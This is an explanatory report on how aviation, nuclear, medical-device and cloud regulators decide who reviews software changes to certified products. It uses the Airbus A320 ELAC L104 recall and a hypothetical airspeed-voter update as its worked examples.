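# Staged review of frequent software updates to safety-critical systems and AI models

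## What is staged review, and why is it needed?

In staged review, each change to a product that a regulator has already approved gets scrutiny in proportion to its risk. The maker only has to record the lowest-risk changes, a reviewer close to the product checks riskier ones, and the regulator's own specialists examine those that could do the most harm. Authorities that oversee aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and government cloud services all use some version of staged review. They need it because software can be changed easily and often, and no authority can examine every update with equal care.

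One computer in the Airbus A320 family of airliners has had a long series of software updates. The elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, turns commands from the pilot or autopilot into movements of the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. It is part of the aircraft design certified by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Airbus releases ELAC software in numbered standards. A notice from the U.S. Department of Transportation lists the early ones in order as L80, L81, L83, L91 and L97+, the last of which was better at detecting blocked angle-of-attack sensors. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2022-0028* (2022) lists five more, from L98 to L103, and requires airlines to replace them all with L103+.

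That last replacement was slow. Simulations had shown that if two or three airspeed probes on an A320neo (the version with newer engines) gave similar wrong readings, the aircraft might respond badly as it lifted off. No crew had encountered the problem in service. In June 2021 EASA gave airlines seven days to amend the flight manual, so that pilots would check airspeed more carefully during take-off and abort if they could not trust the readings. Airbus published instructions for installing the corrected software in October. Early in 2022 EASA consulted on making the new software compulsory, and from March airlines had nine months to install it. An airline could fly for about seventeen months relying on the crew procedure instead of the corrected software. Review accounts for only part of that time, since Airbus also had to develop the software and airlines had to install it.

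The next software standard, L104, itself introduced a problem. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched nose-down without any command. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), an analysis by a co-author of DO-178C, a standard for airborne software. Airbus concluded that L104 had left the computer vulnerable to data corruption by high-energy particles. EASA has since called the problem "a susceptibility introduced by a software update".

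The worst case EASA foresaw was an elevator movement violent enough to overload the airframe. EASA's emergency order of 28 November 2025, later replaced by its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), required airlines to return to L103+ before the next flight. The only exception was a short flight without passengers to a place that could do the work. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration issued a matching order, published in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of all Airbus aircraft in service, according to *Single Event Upset*, a note from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC.

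When a regulator reviews every update in depth, fixes arrive late and people keep using a product with a known fault. If it reviews little, a dangerous change can reach the whole fleet before anyone notices. The L104 case does not prove that EASA reviewed too little. The U.S. investigation was still open in May 2026, Airbus had released no further details, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether a closer review would have found the weakness.

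### Certificates, baselines and reviewers

A certificate is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules in a stated configuration. Its name (type certificate, premarket approval, authorization) and legal effect vary by sector. The finding rests on evidence about a particular version, and this approved version is the baseline against which reviewers compare a change. For L104, the baseline was L103+. Airlines could still go back to L103+, and Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) reports, citing industry sources, that doing so would ground about two-thirds of the affected jets only fairly briefly.

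Change classification means assigning a change to a risk class, which determines who reviews it. The central reviewer is the authority with final responsibility for the certificate, such as a national regulator's headquarters. A local reviewer is anyone who reviews changes on the central reviewer's behalf or nearer the product. Escalation means moving a change from the local reviewer to the central one.

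"Local" here describes delegated authority and may have nothing to do with geography. A regulator's regional office is a local reviewer, but so is an accredited laboratory on another continent, or an engineer on the manufacturer's own payroll whom the regulator has authorised to sign on its behalf. For medical devices the local reviewer is often a business. A former policy expert at the UK device regulator explained the arrangement to Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*: private companies hire technical and regulatory experts and carry out the assessment for the authority in each country. (The study rests on about five hours of conversation with five practitioners. It is good evidence of what such people run into, and weak evidence of how often.)

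### The four routes

Most schemes use four basic routes, although the names and subdivisions differ. The software changes below are examples, and a real scheme might place any of them one step higher or lower.

1. Keep a record. The maker makes the change, logs it and shows the log to an auditor on request. A cloud provider installing the month's routine operating-system patches would usually go this way.
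2. Notify the authority. The maker goes ahead without permission but reports what it did. The same provider might move its existing search function to a newer version of the same database.
3. Obtain local approval. The change waits for a delegate's signature. The maker of a hospital monitor might redraw the screen that displays heart rate, and an accredited body would check that nurses can still read the alarms.
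4. Obtain central approval. The change waits for the authority itself. The maker of an implanted defibrillator might rewrite the routine that decides when to deliver a shock.

Classifying a change can be quite mechanical. FedRAMP, the U.S. government programme that assesses cloud services for federal use, gives providers a fixed order of questions in its *Significant Change Notification* (2026). The provider first asks whether the change is significant, and then whether it alters the service's certification class. If it alters the class, the service needs a new assessment. If not, the provider asks whether the change is routine and recurring, and then whether it is transformative. A significant change that fits none of these categories is adaptive.

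An adaptive change adjusts something that already exists, while a transformative one adds, replaces or removes something. An older draft, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, set different requirements for each type of change. Routine changes needed no notice, adaptive ones needed notice within ten business days of completion, and for transformative ones the provider was supposed to bring in an outside assessor. Because the order of the draft's questions made "adaptive" the default class, a provider who could not fit a significant change anywhere else still had to report it.

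### Risk, competence and timing

A single classification often settles how risky a change is, who is competent to judge it, and whether the review comes before or after release. People therefore tend to treat these separate questions as one, which confuses arguments about whether a scheme is strict enough.

The risk a change poses is separate from the competence needed to assess it. A dangerous change may be easy to assess, while one that looks mild may be beyond the expertise of the local reviewer's staff. The U.S. Air Force has treated these separately in its rules for modified aircraft. Its airworthiness bulletin *AWB-120B* lists a "Serious" or "High" risk before mitigation as one of the conditions for reporting a modification upward. The earlier *AWB-120A* also let delegates cite a program's complexity or a lack of suitably qualified engineers, which are facts about the reviewer's situation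 more than about the hazard.

If a review scheme ignores competence, a reviewer with the right formal role may be unable to see the problem. The research director of a device company told Crabtree and colleagues that assessors could ask for the source code but do not, because they lack the expertise. Instead, they check that the company followed a proper development process, which is a real check but not of the code itself.

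The timing of a review can also change while the reviewer stays the same. *PMA Postapproval Requirements*, from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says that the holder of a premarket approval (PMA) must get the FDA's agreement before making any change that affects a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes an exception for certain labelling and manufacturing changes that make a device safer. These may take effect before the written approval arrives, though the FDA still reviews them later. The FDA's conditions of approval exclude software from this exception, so a manufacturer may add a quality check to its production line before receiving written approval but cannot use the same route for a safety fix in the code.

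By contrast, since February 2026 FedRAMP has let a cloud provider with a government customer improve its own service by giving notice instead of asking permission, according to its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026). Under its *Significant Change Notifications*, however, FedRAMP may still require a provider to get advance approval as a condition of a corrective action plan. If two providers had the same update with the same risk, only the one under such a condition would have to wait for approval.

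Regulators in different sectors also get involved at different times. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of U.S. experts, observes that the Federal Aviation Administration usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the U.S. road-safety regulator more often does so near the end. Brake failures and flight-control failures can both kill people, so risk alone cannot explain the difference.

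### Why software strains the scheme

Regulators designed most of these frameworks with hardware in mind. A new valve or bracket takes months to design and manufacture, and an engineer can usually name the neighbouring parts it will load. Engineers can change software faster, but they can't usually name the other parts of the system that a change will affect.

The most obvious problem is that review is slower than software development. The former regulator in the study by Crabtree and colleagues conceded a gap between the speed of approval and the speed that software developers are comfortable with. The device company's research director said that a maker can lose up to a year and a half if the authority judges a change substantial and asks for a new clinical trial and a new filing. Frequent small updates may also each fall below the threshold for review but together amount to a different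 product. Makers also adapt to slow review. FedRAMP acknowledges that its old permission rule was one of the largest incentives for building separate government versions of cloud services.

A small edit can also have effects far from the lines that the programmer changed, and Daniels offers a plausible account of how this happened with L104. A high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a processor, turning a 0 into a 1. Aircraft designers guard against this mainly with redundancy, in which several channels do the same calculation and the system discards any result that differs from the rest. Software can add another layer of protection. In the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his fellow developers kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

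These protections do not cover a new function until someone extends them to it. If nobody does, the aircraft has a new weak spot, even though every old safeguard still works and passes its tests. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and whose data lacked enough protection of this kind, though he says he is guessing. If he is right, a reviewer who checked only whether the new code worked in normal conditions could well have approved it.

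Security updates pose a further problem because delaying them is also dangerous. Once a vulnerability is public, attackers can try it against every unpatched copy, and a longer review gives them more time. FedRAMP's 2025 draft definitions therefore excluded vulnerability fixes from "significant change". That is a sensible default for cloud services, but it works badly for machines that move. A car-security specialist in the study by Crabtree and colleagues explained that encryption is the normal way to protect the data a car's control systems exchange, but if the brakes depend on that data, an attacker who removes the key can stop the car from braking. Such a fix affects safety as well as security, so it needs a reviewer who understands both.

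Withholding updates is less likely to keep a system safe when the system uses machine learning. Engineers specify a learned component largely through its training data, and no dataset covers everything the component will encounter. The National Academies committee gives the example of an automated vehicle that encounters a type of vehicle missing from its training data. Its developers must collect new data, retrain the perception software, and adjust how the automated vehicle drives around that type, and they will have to do this repeatedly as other gaps appear. If a regulator keeps such a system at its baseline, the risk will still change as conditions on the road change.

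These issues affect software-defined products and frontier models most. A software-defined product is one whose software determines most of what it does, so the maker can change its behaviour after sale without changing the hardware. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. The National Academies committee thought that safety-critical industries' existing tools for managing software might be adequate for some kinds of machine learning, but was less confident about generative AI, which includes today's frontier models.

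## How do aviation and nuclear regulators decide who reviews a change?

Aviation and nuclear regulators have written rules for deciding who reviews a change, but the rules use different criteria. The U.S. Air Force rates the worst hazard a change could create. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers how much the change affects the aircraft. EASA also considers how far it can trust the applicant, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the change with the safety analysis behind the plant's licence. The same update can therefore go to the central reviewer under one rule and stay with the maker's own engineers under another.

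A hypothetical update helps show where the rules differ. A controller reads three sensors and acts on the middle value, so that one bad sensor cannot make it act on a false reading. Operators complain that a flickering sensor makes the output jump slightly, so the maker rewrites the software. In the new version, if one sensor disagrees with the other two for more than two seconds, the controller acts on the average of the other two and ignores the third until a technician resets it.

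The rewrite works well in ordinary use but can go wrong after a temporary sensor fault. Suppose the sensors are airspeed probes on an aircraft flying at 250 knots, and ice blocks one of them for ten seconds. The old software would use that probe again once the ice melted, while the new software ignores it for the rest of the flight. If another probe then fails and reads 150, the old software takes the middle value of 150, 250 and 250, which is correct. The new software averages 150 and 250 and acts on 200. Nearly the same code could run in a nuclear plant, where the sensors would measure the water level in a steam generator (the vessel where reactor heat boils water for the turbine) and the controller would set the flow of water into it.

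### The U.S. Air Force: the worst hazard

The U.S. Air Force's rule is in bulletin AWB-120B, *Modification Airworthiness, Relatedness and Reportability Determination* (2024). It applies to any permanent or temporary change to an aircraft that already holds an Air Force approval, including changes to software, manuals and the missions the aircraft flies.

Engineers in the office that manages the aircraft first decide whether the change affects airworthiness by going through the Defense Department's handbook of airworthiness criteria, subsection by subsection. They skip the criteria on systems engineering and system safety, presumably because almost any change would touch those. If the change calls for a check against even one of the remaining criteria, it is airworthiness-related, even if someone has already done the check. For an unrelated change, the process ends with a description, a statement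 that it is unrelated and a signature.

For a related change, the engineers list the credible hazards under each subsection and rate how severe and probable each one is. They rate the unmitigated risk, meaning the risk before the project carries out its planned tests and safeguards. *Determining Reportability of Modifications* (2011), an earlier U.S. Air Force bulletin on the same decision, explained that development work should bring every risk down to an acceptable level, but none of that work has happened when the engineers classify the change. If they could assume its success, nearly every change would look safe. However, AWB-120B lets them count evidence that a recognised authority has already approved, such as environmental tests on a unit certified for another aircraft.

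Who reviews the change then depends on its single worst hazard. If that hazard's risk is "Serious" or "High", the change is "reportable". Under the U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Flight Authorizations* (2016), the central technical authority approves reportable changes, and authorised delegates approve the others. Each delegate is either the chief engineer of one aircraft programme or a director of engineering who oversees several. Under AWB-120B, certain material substitutions in metal parts are also reportable whenever a failure could be critical or catastrophic, however improbable it is.

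The sensor update is airworthiness-related because it changes how the flight controls behave after a failure. The worst outcome is a crash, which is catastrophic, so the classification depends on probability. The 2011 bulletin called a hazard "remote" if its probability over the life of the item was below one in a thousand but above one in a million, and "improbable" if it was lower. In MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's general safety standard, a catastrophic hazard is Serious if remote and only Medium if improbable. On that scale, an estimate of one in 500,000 would send the update to the central authority and an estimate of one in two million would leave it with a delegate, but nobody can predict the failures of new software that precisely.

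The Air Force also wants the engineers to decide whether a change is airworthiness-related before it awards the contract, though the 2011 bulletin warned that detailed technical data may not exist by then. The bulletin offered eight screening questions, such as whether the change requires a formal flight test or affects any flight-critical logic, but said that no "cookbook" would let a novice classify changes. Under AWB-120B, the engineers should consult qualified specialists when identifying and rating hazards.

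Delegates may escalate a change that the rule would leave with them, but they may not downgrade one that the rule assigns to a higher authority. The Air Force has tightened this since 2011, when a delegate who saw special circumstances could ask the central authority for guidance on either escalating or downgrading a change. A one-way rule makes sense because a wrong downgrade can put a dangerous aircraft in the air, while an unnecessary escalation wastes specialists' time. But the rule restricts only what delegates do with a risk rating, so it doesn't prevent errors by a delegate who honestly but wrongly rates a hazard as improbable.

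The main check on such mistakes is a yearly report in which each director-level delegate lists every decision on whether a change was related and whether it was reportable. The central authority can use these reports to notice an office that never finds a Serious hazard, though probably too late to stop a particular change. The 2016 bulletin also requires a new flight authorization for any change to the approved configuration or the accepted risks, since such a change alters the baseline. If a delegate issues the new authorization, it must expire no later than the central authority's authorization for the baseline aircraft.

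### U.S. civil aviation: the effect on the aircraft

The FAA classifies design changes as minor or major under Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate substantially the whole design again, the maker must apply for a new type certificate.

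This test is quick to apply because it requires no risk matrix or probability estimate, but the result depends heavily on how one interprets "appreciable". Several items on the list suit hardware much better than software. An engineer can weigh a new bracket and calculate the load on neighbouring parts, but these measures don't apply to code, so the class of a software change depends on reliability, operational characteristics and the catch-all at the end.

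Most engineers would probably classify the sensor update as major, because it makes the redundancy among the aircraft's probes less reliable. The maker could argue that the aircraft flies as before while all the probes work, but redundancy exists for the times when they don't. The classification matters because the maker can approve a minor change by a method the FAA accepts, before sending the FAA any supporting data. For a major change, the maker must show compliance and obtain FAA approval.

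Owners who want to alter an individual aircraft, for example by installing equipment that the original design did not include, can sometimes use a field approval. An inspector from the FAA's local office examines the technical data for the alteration and approves it for that aircraft. More complex alterations need a supplemental type certificate, which is an approval of the modified design and involves the FAA's certification engineers. New flight-control software for a whole fleet would be far beyond what a local inspector should approve alone.

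Even a major change may get most of its review inside the company that designed it. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a manufacturer to act for it, and selected employees of the manufacturer make findings on the FAA's behalf. When a change is classified as major, someone must make these findings for the FAA, but the FAA decides separately which ones to keep for its own engineers. In the Air Force's scheme, by contrast, the classification itself determines whether a delegate or the central authority approves the change.

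Congress restricted this delegation after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 covers features of large airliners whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Before the FAA delegates a finding needed to certify such a feature, it must itself review and validate the finding's assumptions about human behaviour, unless it considers the matter routine. One assumption behind the sensor update would be that pilots notice a wrong airspeed and respond correctly in time. If the update required an amended certificate, the FAA would have to validate that assumption before it could let the manufacturer's authorised staff check the rest.

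### EASA: the chance of a missed error

EASA also divides changes into minor and major. Its definition is close to the FAA's but adds noise and emissions. A company that holds EASA's approval as a design organisation can classify its own changes and approve the minor ones. It can also earn the right to approve certain major changes. For the remaining major changes, EASA decides how much of the company's evidence to check, which it calls its level of involvement. Regulation (EU) 2019/897 made this decision a formal part of certification.

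The applicant first divides its planned evidence into groups. For the sensor update, these might cover software development, how the flight controls behave after failures, and the warnings pilots receive. For each group, the applicant assesses how likely it is that non-compliance with the rules has gone unnoticed, and how much it would affect safety. It then proposes how far EASA should be involved, and EASA makes the decision.

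The regulation requires the assessment to consider at least the design's novelty, complexity and criticality, and the applicant's performance and experience in the relevant field. EASA's guidance combines these into four risk classes. In the lowest class, EASA accepts the applicant's work on that group without checking it. In the highest, it examines a large share of the data and takes part in many of the tests.

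EASA is thus estimating the chance that its own review would find an error that the applicant's process missed. Daniels' guess about the L104 software, that a new function lacked the cross-checks protecting older ones, describes such an error. If a company with an excellent record submitted the sensor update and had used similar logic before, EASA might read only part of the evidence. If a newcomer submitted identical code, EASA's specialists would probably read far more of the evidence and attend the tests.

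The unequal treatment is reasonable if past performance predicts future errors, since a regulator with few software specialists gains little by rechecking a company that rarely makes mistakes. But a company's rating reflects earlier projects, so if it has since lost experienced staff or hurried its work, the rating may stay high until something goes wrong. EASA does at least rate each technical field separately, so a good record in wing design does not raise a company's rating for software.

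### U.S. nuclear plants: departure from the licensed analysis

The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, allows the licensee, the company that holds a plant's operating licence, to change the plant without prior approval as long as the change stays close enough to the plant's final safety analysis report. Every licensed plant has such a report, which describes the plant, the accidents its designers considered and the calculations showing that it would withstand them. The eCFR, the U.S. government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the text in force on 9 July 2026 under the title *Changes, tests, and experiments*.

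The licensee starts by asking whether the work is a "change" in the rule's sense. It is if it adds, removes or modifies something in a way that affects a design function, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. The licensee then checks whether it would have to alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. If so, it needs a licence amendment from the NRC. If not, it works through eight criteria, and must still get an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

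1. increase the frequency of an accident in the report by more than a minimal amount
2. increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction, again by more than a minimal amount
3. increase the consequences of an accident in the report by more than a minimal amount
4. increase the consequences of such an equipment malfunction by more than a minimal amount
5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover
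6. make possible a malfunction of important equipment with a result that the report does not cover
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
8. depart from a method of calculation that the report relies on

If none of these applies, the licensee can make the change. It must write down its reasons and, for a change to the plant itself, keep the record until the licence ends. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation. NRC inspectors examine a sample of the evaluations, usually after the changes are in service.

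None of the eight criteria measures how dangerous the equipment is. A licensee doesn't need approval to modify a system whose failure could damage the reactor, provided the safety analysis still holds. But it may need approval to adopt a better method of calculating fuel temperatures, even if it changes no equipment.

Without the restriction on methods, a licensee could install a weaker pump, adopt a more optimistic computer model at the same time, and calculate a larger safety margin even though the plant had got worse. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, NRC staff concluded in 1997 that comparing results from two different methods was not a valid basis for a decision under 50.59. The licensee has to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same valid method. It may alter a method without an amendment only if the results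 are conservative or essentially the same, or if it switches to a method the NRC has already approved for that use.

The baseline also changes, because for each new evaluation the licensee treats the report as including the effects of changes it has already made under the rule. This keeps the comparison close to the real plant, but none of the eight criteria requires the licensee to assess the combined effect of a long series of minimal increases.

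Whether a nuclear plant needs prior approval for the sensor update depends on which failures its original safety analysis report covered. If a controller wrongly reads the water level as high, it reduces the flow of water into the steam generator. Suppose the plant has four steam generators, each with its own controller, and all four controllers get the new software. A shared flaw could then reduce the flow to all of them. If the report considered only one controller failing at a time, a simultaneous failure could be a malfunction with a new result, and the licensee would need a license amendment. If the report already covers a complete loss of this water supply, the result might not be new. The licensee could then install the same code without prior approval, provided that any increase in the likelihood of a malfunction is minimal and no other criterion requires an amendment.

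### Digital controls and the missing analysis

That possibility of simultaneous failure made the eight criteria hard to apply when plants began replacing analogue controls with digital ones. Separate analogue devices can also share a fault, but identical copies of a program share every programming error. In 2002, the NRC endorsed industry guidance on digital upgrades, which licensees used to justify making changes without prior approval. NRC inspectors reviewed the paperwork and found that licensees had justified these changes inconsistently.

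The NRC clarified its position in 2018, after more than three years of work with the industry and more than 50 public meetings. According to *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, reactor owners could use "qualitative assessments" to show that a digital change to a safety-related system would not make malfunctions more likely. For example, an engineer could argue from the quality of the design and its operating history without calculating a failure rate. This made the rule usable for software, which rarely has reliable failure rates, but it also gave more weight to the owner's judgement.

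The trade association and the NRC also disagreed about malfunctions that nobody had analysed. The association was writing an appendix on digital changes for its general 50.59 guidance, and issued a draft as the NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020). Under the original version, Revision 0, a malfunction could have a "different" result only if a safety analysis had already evaluated that malfunction. The NRC objected that a licensee could not rule out a different result merely because there was no earlier analysis to compare it with. Otherwise, gaps in the original analysis would let licensees change more without approval. The association submitted a revised appendix in May 2020, and the NRC endorsed it "with additions" in *RG 1.187, Rev. 2*, its own guide to 50.59.

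### The amendments proposed in 2026

The NRC proposed two changes to 50.59 in July 2026. One would let licensees use probabilistic risk assessment, which models how combinations of failures could lead to an accident, to show that an increase is minimal under the first two criteria. For existing plants, the main measures would be how often the reactor core would be damaged and how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape early in an accident. The licensee would also have to preserve safety margins and independent layers of protection, and its model would have to cover the plant change and have been accepted by the NRC in an earlier application. Licensees could still use engineering judgement instead, and the other six criteria would still apply.

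This would bring the nuclear rule closer to the Air Force's, because who reviews the change could depend partly on an estimate of risk. For the sensor update, that estimate would depend heavily on how often the modellers expect copies of the same software to fail together, which is the hardest part for engineers to estimate.

The other proposal, on the criterion for calculation methods, would let a licensee with an NRC-approved programme for testing its models adopt some new methods without further approval. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages licensees from using better tools, because even an improved method can require an amendment.

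The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July, with comments due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). It was probably still pending in early October. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC called a different rule the first major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order that prompted both rules.

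### Where the rules disagree

| Rule | What it measures | Who classifies first | Likely review of the sensor update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, AWB-120B | Worst hazard before new safeguards | Engineers in the aircraft's programme office | Central authority if the hazard is remote, a delegate if it is improbable |
| FAA, Part 21 | Effect on the aircraft | The maker | Major change, with findings by the FAA or by authorised staff at the maker |
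| EASA, level of involvement | Chance and impact of a missed error, including the applicant's record | The maker, which also proposes EASA's involvement | Major change, with closer checks if the logic is new or the maker's record is weak |
| NRC, 10 CFR 50.59 | Departure from the licensed safety analysis | The licensee | Prior approval if the analysis does not cover a simultaneous failure |

The rules differ most on simple changes to safety-critical systems. Suppose a company with an excellent record corrects one number in flight-control software that it has maintained for years. The Air Force's engineers would have to consider the worst harm a wrong number could cause, and might well send the correction to the central authority. EASA could leave most of the checking to the company, because the work is simple and familiar and the company is reliable. EASA's approach saves more of the specialists'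 time but gives less protection against a good company's rare mistake.

A wrong classification would also tend to have a different cause in each scheme. Air Force engineers might underestimate a probability, and a civil manufacturer might persuade itself that an effect is not appreciable. EASA might trust a company whose standards have slipped. A nuclear licensee might carefully compare its change with an analysis that omitted the relevant failure.

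In all four schemes, people close to the product make the first classification. They know it best, but they often work for the organisation that wants the change, and the regulator may not learn of their decision until later. EASA sees the proposed level of involvement before it approves a major change, but it may never see a company's individual decisions that changes are minor. The Air Force's central authority may wait up to a year for the list of its delegates' decisions, and the NRC up to two years for a licensee's summary. At the San Onofre plant in California, the licensee judged that most of the design changes in its replacement steam generators needed no prior approval, and tubes in them later wore out far too early. Software can spread further in the same time, since an airline can install a misclassified update on its whole fleet well before a yearly list would be due.

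## How much of the original safety evidence survives a change?

A maker that changes a certified product has to show that the new version is safe, but much of the evidence behind the original certificate may concern parts that the change doesn't touch. In incremental certification, the maker keeps the evidence that is still valid after the change and redoes the rest. This saves a lot of work, but it is safe only if the maker can tell which evidence is still valid.

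DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, calls for a change impact analysis, which traces the requirements, components, hazards and tests that a change affects. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) requires the analysis to establish how far the change extends, what it affects and what the maker has to verify again. The maker then does that verification and gives the FAA a summary of the analysis.

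### Tracing an edit

The analysis starts from the baseline. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) advises makers to list the faults the update will correct and the functions it will add, then look for changes in tools, hardware and configuration data as well as the code. A new compiler version, for example, can produce different machine code from the same source code.

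The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003) set out the tracing itself in more detail. It dates from the time of the previous standard, DO-178B, and the FAA's *Order 8110.49A* (2018) has since revised it, but its steps are still a good description of the work:

1. Requirements and design: find the requirements and parts of the architecture that the edit affects.
2. Code and interfaces: find the components that exchange data with the edited one, or that control when it runs.
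3. Timing and memory: check that the software still finishes on time and fits in the available memory.
4. Hazards: check whether the edit changes a known hazard, a safety margin, a warning or what the crew must do.
5. Tests: decide which tests to rerun, which to rewrite and which to add.

In the 2003 order, the FAA also said that a change might affect safety if it left less than 5 percent of memory or 10 percent of processing time spare, or if the maker had to redo more than half of its analysis of how components interact. However, the FAA did not allow makers to use the number of changed lines of code to show that a change is minor.

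### A worked example

After the update described earlier, the airspeed controller's software ignores a probe that disagrees with the other two, and averages those two, until a technician resets it. Engineers call the part that combines the readings a voter. In this example, the same processor also runs a cabin-pressure controller in a separate partition with its own memory and share of processing time.

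| Component | Status | How the edit reaches it | Evidence to keep | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reader | Unaffected | It sends the same readings as before | Its reviews and tests | None |
| Voter | Modified | It has a new rule, a timer and a record of which probe to ignore | Very little | Reviews, tests and failure analysis |
| Control law, which turns airspeed into elevator movement | Unchanged but affected | It receives an average instead of the middle reading | Tests of its own calculations | Tests with the new voter, including probe failures |
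| Pilot warning | Unchanged but affected | It can clear while the voter still ignores a probe | Tests of the display | Hazard analysis and simulator trials |
| Technician's reset | New | The old software had no reset | None | Everything, including proof that it can't run in flight |
| Cabin-pressure controller | Unaffected if the partition holds | It shares the processor | Tests of its functions | Timing and partition checks |

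In this example, the edit creates a problem in the pilot warning, which nobody edited. The warning appears when the probes disagree. If ice blocks a probe and then melts, all three agree again and the warning clears, but the voter still excludes one. The pilots would think the aircraft was using all three probes when it was using only two.

The hazard analysis has to change too, because a second bad probe can now mislead the controller even after the ice has melted. If ice blocks the first probe for ten seconds an hour before landing, the aircraft is exposed to this hazard for about 360 times as long as with the old software.

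The edit could also affect the other functions through timing. Suppose everything on the processor must finish within 10 milliseconds and the old software takes 8.8. If the new voter adds 0.3 milliseconds, the spare time falls from 12 to 9 percent, which is below the FAA's warning level. The maker would then have to check the timing of every function that shares the processor.

Next, the maker selects regression tests, which are old tests rerun to check that a change has broken nothing. Automated bench tests are usually cheap enough to rerun in full, so the selection matters most for flight tests and simulator trials. The maker also needs new tests for faults the old ones didn't cover. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the current industry guideline for developing aircraft systems puts more emphasis on testing for unintended behaviour, for example with out-of-range inputs,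 noisy data or interrupted power.

Some old tests no longer match the design. One such test might block a probe for ten seconds and check that the controller uses it again afterwards. The new software fails that test because the maker designed it to ignore the probe. An engineer could rewrite the expected result, but the failure is a clear sign that the update has removed some of the aircraft's redundancy.

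The maker has to justify any safety work it does not repeat. Under the 2003 order, software counted as unaffected only if it was unchanged and analyses of control flow, data flow, memory and timing showed that the change did not affect it. If a component was affected but unchanged, the maker might not have to remeasure how thoroughly the tests exercised its internal code, but it had to retest the component's connections and affected functions.

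Evidence can also stop applying when the software stays the same but its use changes. The FAA gave the example of a computer approved for piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet and then installed on a corporate jet flying at 50,000 feet.

### What makes reuse legitimate

After changing one component, a maker can reuse evidence about another only if it can show that the two are separate. Aviation relies on such separation for user-modifiable software, the parts of an approved system that airlines may change without involving the FAA again, provided that a protection mechanism stops their changes from affecting the rest. The 2003 order required makers to develop any software that provides this protection to the same standard as the most critical software in the system, and the protection could not depend on anything the airline does.

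Settings within the modifiable part can interact even when that part is separated from the rest. If an airline can adjust ten settings with five values each, there are nearly ten million combinations. The FAA therefore expected makers to verify particular sets of values, and generally did not accept tests that covered each setting's range separately.

Separate components still exchange data, so each depends on assumptions about the others. In *Modular Certification*, a 2002 report for NASA, the SRI International computer scientist John Rushby proposed listing what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. An engineer can then replace one component and keep the evidence about its neighbours, as long as the replacement gives the same guarantees under the same assumptions. Rushby also argued that the lists must cover what happens when something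 fails.

The new voter still sends the control law a single airspeed in knots, so the interface looks the same, but its guarantee is weaker when probes fail. The old voter guaranteed a correct airspeed if no more than one probe was wrong at a time, while the new one guarantees it only if no more than one probe has failed since the last reset. If the control law's safety evidence assumed the old guarantee, that evidence is no longer valid.

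Aviation has adopted modular certification only in part. DO-297, industry guidance from 2005 on computers that run several aircraft functions, lets makers gain acceptance for hardware modules and applications in steps. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, because whether software is hazardous depends on the system around it. A maker can reuse evidence about a component on another aircraft, but someone must still check that the evidence applies to that aircraft.

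### Safety cases that change with the product

Evidence is also easier to reuse if the maker has recorded what each piece was meant to prove. A safety case records this in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the claim that one iced probe cannot mislead the controller might rest on failure tests of the old voter. When the maker replaces the voter, a reviewer can follow the links from those tests to the claims that have lost their support.

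*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a procedure for when the software changes or a monitor keeps raising alerts. Engineers reopen the claims that may no longer hold, rank them by how critical they are to safety and how much new evidence would cost, and then decide whether each needs a mathematical proof, a simulation or a manual review. Tools can automate some of this work, but engineers still have to supply the missing evidence.

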